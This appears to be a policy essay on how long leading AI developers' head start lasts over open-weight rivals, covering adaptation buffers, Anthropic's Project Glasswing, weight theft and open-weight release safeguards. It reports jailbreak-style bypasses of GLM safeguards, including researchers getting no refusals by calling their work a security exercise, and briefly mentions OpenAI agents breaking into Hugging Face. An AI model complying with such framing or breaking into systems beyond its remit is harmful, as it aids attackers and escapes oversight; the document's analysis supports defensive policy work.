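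This reply is convincing for an agreement that binds only the leaders, but such an agreement stops working once followers reach the limit. To make it last, the leaders would have to bring in the followers or persuade governments to restrain them. A follower that has to stop at the same level as OpenAI loses its chance to overtake, so the objection gets stronger as the agreement becomes more effective. The best protection is probably to have a government, rather than the leading firms, set the limits and choose the inspectors. That makes it harder for the leaders to write rules that suit them, but it doesn't prevent a government from favouring its own companies.

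### Holding back with rivals months behind

The followers' progress sets a rough upper limit on how long the leaders can pause together. If the leaders stopped, open-weight developers would close the eight-point gap on Epoch AI's index in about seven months at the recent pace. If a perplexity cap halved the leaders' progress, closing the gap would take a little over a year. Followers might take longer because they learn from the leaders' methods and outputs, and the leaders also have some extra time because of their unreleased models.

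Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is far too short for that. The project therefore favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also wants coordination with China, and praises the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing to report AI incidents. Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time safety needs, but neither thinks a few American firms can get years of extra time by themselves.

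Agreements among the leading labs can do more about dangers that require enormous computing power. Automating AI research on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic takes far more chips than Moonshot has, so a joint limit on it could remain useful after followers had matched the leaders' older models. Joint limits would do much less about cyberattacks, because a Chinese open-weight model can supply the capability the leaders withheld within months.

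Inspections and containment depend least on the leading labs keeping their lead. OpenAI doesn't fall behind Moonshot by letting Apollo Research examine its agents, and a model can't break into anyone's website during a training run with no internet access, however good the competition is. The three frontier developers could keep such promises indefinitely. An agreement to stop training would be much harder to keep, and Chinese developers would be catching up during the months when it would be easiest to keep.

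## Using the leaders' head start

Being first gives the leading developers some time even if none of them pauses. In the months before followers reach a dangerous capability, governments and companies can learn what it does, repair the systems it threatens and prepare for attacks. This works only if the lead lasts longer than the repairs take.

### Adaptation buffers

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks good uses. They urge governments to invest in adaptation as well, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. For example, a country adapts when its hospitals become harder to hack, even if just as many criminals have access to the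 same AI model.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner added a time limit, the *adaptation buffer*. This is the period between a capability appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do. In the pattern that Pilz and colleagues modelled, any fixed level of capability quickly gets cheaper, so Toner argues that keeping it from everyone who might misuse it would require more intrusive controls every year. Toner compares this to a world where a bomb needs less uranium each year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that real nuclear controls have been extremely costly, but at least somewhat enforceable because bombs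 depend on enriched uranium.

In terms of dates:

buffer = date the capability is widely available − date defenders know it is coming

Toner wants to move both the start and the end of the buffer, the time defenders have to prepare for a new capability. Testers can forecast capabilities sooner, and developers can keep them private for a while. A good forecast could make the buffer longer than the lag between models, but a leader shortens it by hiding what its model can do. Defenders have to complete every step within the buffer, including persuading people to install the fix.

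Toner acknowledges that this may not be enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking, which would give no warning. The argument also covers only deliberate misuse, and Toner is less hopeful that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

### Early warning from government testers

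In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a simulated company network at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The network has about 20 machines and no active defenders, so the result didn't show that the model could break into a well-run bank. But defenders could use it to estimate roughly what open-weight models might do later in the year. AISI describes the four to seven months by which open-weight models lag as time for defenders to prepare.

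Government tests of open-weight models usually come too late to provide this kind of warning. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released it. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber skills on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out. Defenders could use these reports to learn what attackers already had, but nobody could use them to change the releases. Early testing works best on closed models whose developers cooperate, so it depends on those developers being ahead.

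### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic decided not to put Mythos Preview on general sale because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, describes a restricted release to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

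The model quickly found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. By Anthropic's update of 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

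Repairs to other people's software went much more slowly. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May the serious flaws (those rated high or critical) stood as follows:

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| The model reported | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| People had confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers about | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

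(The 530 include some that Anthropic passed on unchecked, at the maintainers' request.)

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws they knew about, partly because Anthropic had reported many of them recently. But many maintainers are also volunteers, already swamped with poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Companies can move faster with their own code. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model with weaker cyber skills, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

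The software industry normally gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public. A maintainer who learned of a flaw on 22 May had until 20 August, about a week before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. The release came 143 days after the Glasswing announcement, so a normal disclosure period took up nearly two-thirds of that time.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic concedes in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. Starting with widely used software made sense because fixing it protects people who never had access to the model, but a private company still decided whom to protect first.

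Restrictions meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the safeguards on American frontier models kept Hugging Face from using them to investigate, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. In October Anthropic began offering vetted security professionals three levels of access with fewer blocks. That should help those who apply in advance, but a company facing its first serious breach probably won't have applied.

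### Keeping the weights from thieves

A restricted release fails if somebody steals the model's weights, because the thief gets the capability before most defenders do and can remove the safeguards.

The size of a model's weights makes them slower to steal over a network. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed, which would take about 31 hours to copy at 100 megabits a second. If the developer let only one megabit a second leave the machines that hold the weights, copying them would take about 130 days. Written answers need very little bandwidth, so in principle the developer could still serve customers under such a limit, but it wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

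Outsiders can't judge how well the leading firms protect their model weights, because most of the companies that signed the White House commitments disclosed nothing about it. Attackers also may not need the weights. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports that some get access to AI models through illegal resellers, which developers have to stop by checking their customers rather than by guarding their servers.

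Theft of a particular model also matters less over time. Mythos Preview's weights were extremely valuable to a criminal in April, but would be worth much less once anyone could download a similar model. Developers therefore need their strongest security for their newest models, including unannounced ones.

### From April to December 2026

Criminals took an interest in open-weight models before the models had caught up with Mythos Preview. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's safeguards, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The same month, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months.

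Z.ai then trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, by letting it practise in controlled environments, and released the weights at the end of August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the models Anthropic had been preparing for had arrived. If so, they came sooner than expected by Anthropic, which had forecast in June that many other companies would have them within 6 to 12 months. But Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview may have the same type of skill but not be equally good at it. Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. Counting back from its August release gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, while counting back from the October estimate gives March or April,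 close to Mythos Preview.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) identifies a weakness in the patching effort. Software developers often publish a fix some time before users receive it, and the fix can reveal the flaw. In the paper's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in one popular browser during this interval, though it failed against another. Anthropic had found the same kind of ability in Mythos Preview only months earlier. This ability makes slow delivery more dangerous, but it isn't a reason to patch less. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, then deliver them faster. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

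In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

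By then the leaders' next head start had begun. On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated network, and the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). If open-weight models match them about half a year later, defenders have until around the middle of 2027 to prepare.

### Whether the spread of capabilities caused the attacks

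The rise in AI-driven attacks began in September, after GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, so the release may have contributed. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC also names cheap, capable open models as part of the cause.

But the NCSC also names other causes. Attackers were using ready-made software that directs AI agents, originally written for authorised security tests, and some were running it with closed models bought from illegal resellers. This software could have spread in September for unrelated reasons. Attackers could also have used open-weight models from earlier in the year, because the attacks apparently didn't need the abilities that made Mythos Preview special. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved was new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had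 seen.

Attacks can do damage without being novel. The NCSC describes AI agents that work quickly, search exhaustively, learn from their failures and cost little to run. Within minutes, they can find a forgotten password or an unprotected service that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A criminal with such a tool can try many more targets, so the same weaknesses lead to more break-ins. For now, the agents are noisy, which makes them easy to detect.

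Cheap open-weight models therefore probably contributed to an increase in ordinary attacks. There is much weaker evidence that the spread of advanced capabilities, which Glasswing was meant to prepare for, has caused serious harm. Ament and colleagues demonstrated an attack in a test but didn't report criminals carrying one out. The lack of public cases may mean that the patching worked, that attackers haven't learned to use the models well, or that victims and investigators haven't recognised what happened.

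If most of the attacks were preventable, a longer head start might not have stopped them. The victims' weaknesses were familiar long before Mythos Preview, and the Five Eyes warning had come in June. Large software companies used the time well because they had staff, money and early access to the model. A small hospital with an old network needed somebody to fix its weaknesses. A critic of open release quoted by The Next Web notes that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. That is partly an argument for releasing dangerous models later, but also for spending public money on hospital networks.

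### Biology's longer repairs

A software company can write one fix and send it to millions of machines within days, but defences against disease take longer. The fastest vaccine development in history, for Covid-19, took about 11 months from publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisation, nearly twice as long as a half-year head start. Most of the world waited much longer for a dose.

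Toner disclaims expertise in biosecurity but sketches several defences. Some could be ready fairly soon, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and rules requiring suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Better disease monitoring would take longer, and researchers have been seeking a universal flu vaccine for decades.

In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that can help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were on the cusp of doing so. If open-weight models trail by up to ten months in biology too, that buffer had run out by early 2026. The lag may not be the same in biology, since AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities. But no plausible lag is long enough to put the slowest of these defences in place.

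Defenders have one advantage in biology that they lack in software, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions. A DNA supplier that refuses an order can therefore stop even someone with an excellent AI model. Governments should probably put such barriers in place first, because these barriers can work before a vaccine exists. Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the models they release.

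### Safeguards before the weights go out

In November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) set out what an open-weight developer can do to manage risk. Z.ai, the company whose releases most need such a framework, wrote it with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. It starts from the premise that an open-weight developer has to do most of its safety work before release.

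Tse and colleagues consider the setting in which people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a skilled attacker could get out of it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Because anyone can modify an open-weight model, they want developers to treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Including society's resilience makes adaptation part of the release decision, since a model that is too dangerous today might be acceptable a year later if hospitals and software companies have strengthened their defenses.

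They sort models into three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model fully, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, and should suspend the release of a red-zone one. The main safeguards all have substantial limits:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The model never learns the dangerous material | Users can supply the material later, and researchers don't know exactly what to remove |
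| Tamper-resistant training | Makes safety training harder to undo | A little further training often still undoes it |
| Worst-case testing | Shows what an attacker could get from a modified model | Tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are |
| Staged release | Gives vetted users access first | Control ends when the weights are public |
| Separate screening software | Blocks harmful requests and answers | Anyone running the model can turn it off |

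Filtering training data is the most promising of these, because removing a safeguard can't restore a capability the model never had. Models trained on filtered data resist later attempts to teach them the missing material far better than models made safe after training, and they do as well on unrelated tasks. Filtering should suit biology better than cybersecurity. A model can lack detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses and still be good at most jobs, but finding security flaws takes skills close to ordinary programming, and defenders want models that can do it. Z.ai, for example, says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

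Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but Z.ai waited only two weeks, about as long as a maintainer needs to patch one serious flaw. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for their most cyber-capable models, with no end date for the requirement.

The wait also didn't produce strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Their test deserves some suspicion because it came from a competitor, but Ament and colleagues also met no refusals after describing their work as a security exercise. After release, websites that host weights can still check who downloads a model, but they can't control copies that people have already shared.

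A longer delay would have given defenders more time, though perhaps not much more. The usual period for fixing a flaw is 90 days. If Z.ai had held the weights for that long after its announcement, it would have published them on 12 November. But Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and early test results suggested that model might be even better at this kind of work. Defenders would have had the full 90 days only if both companies had waited.
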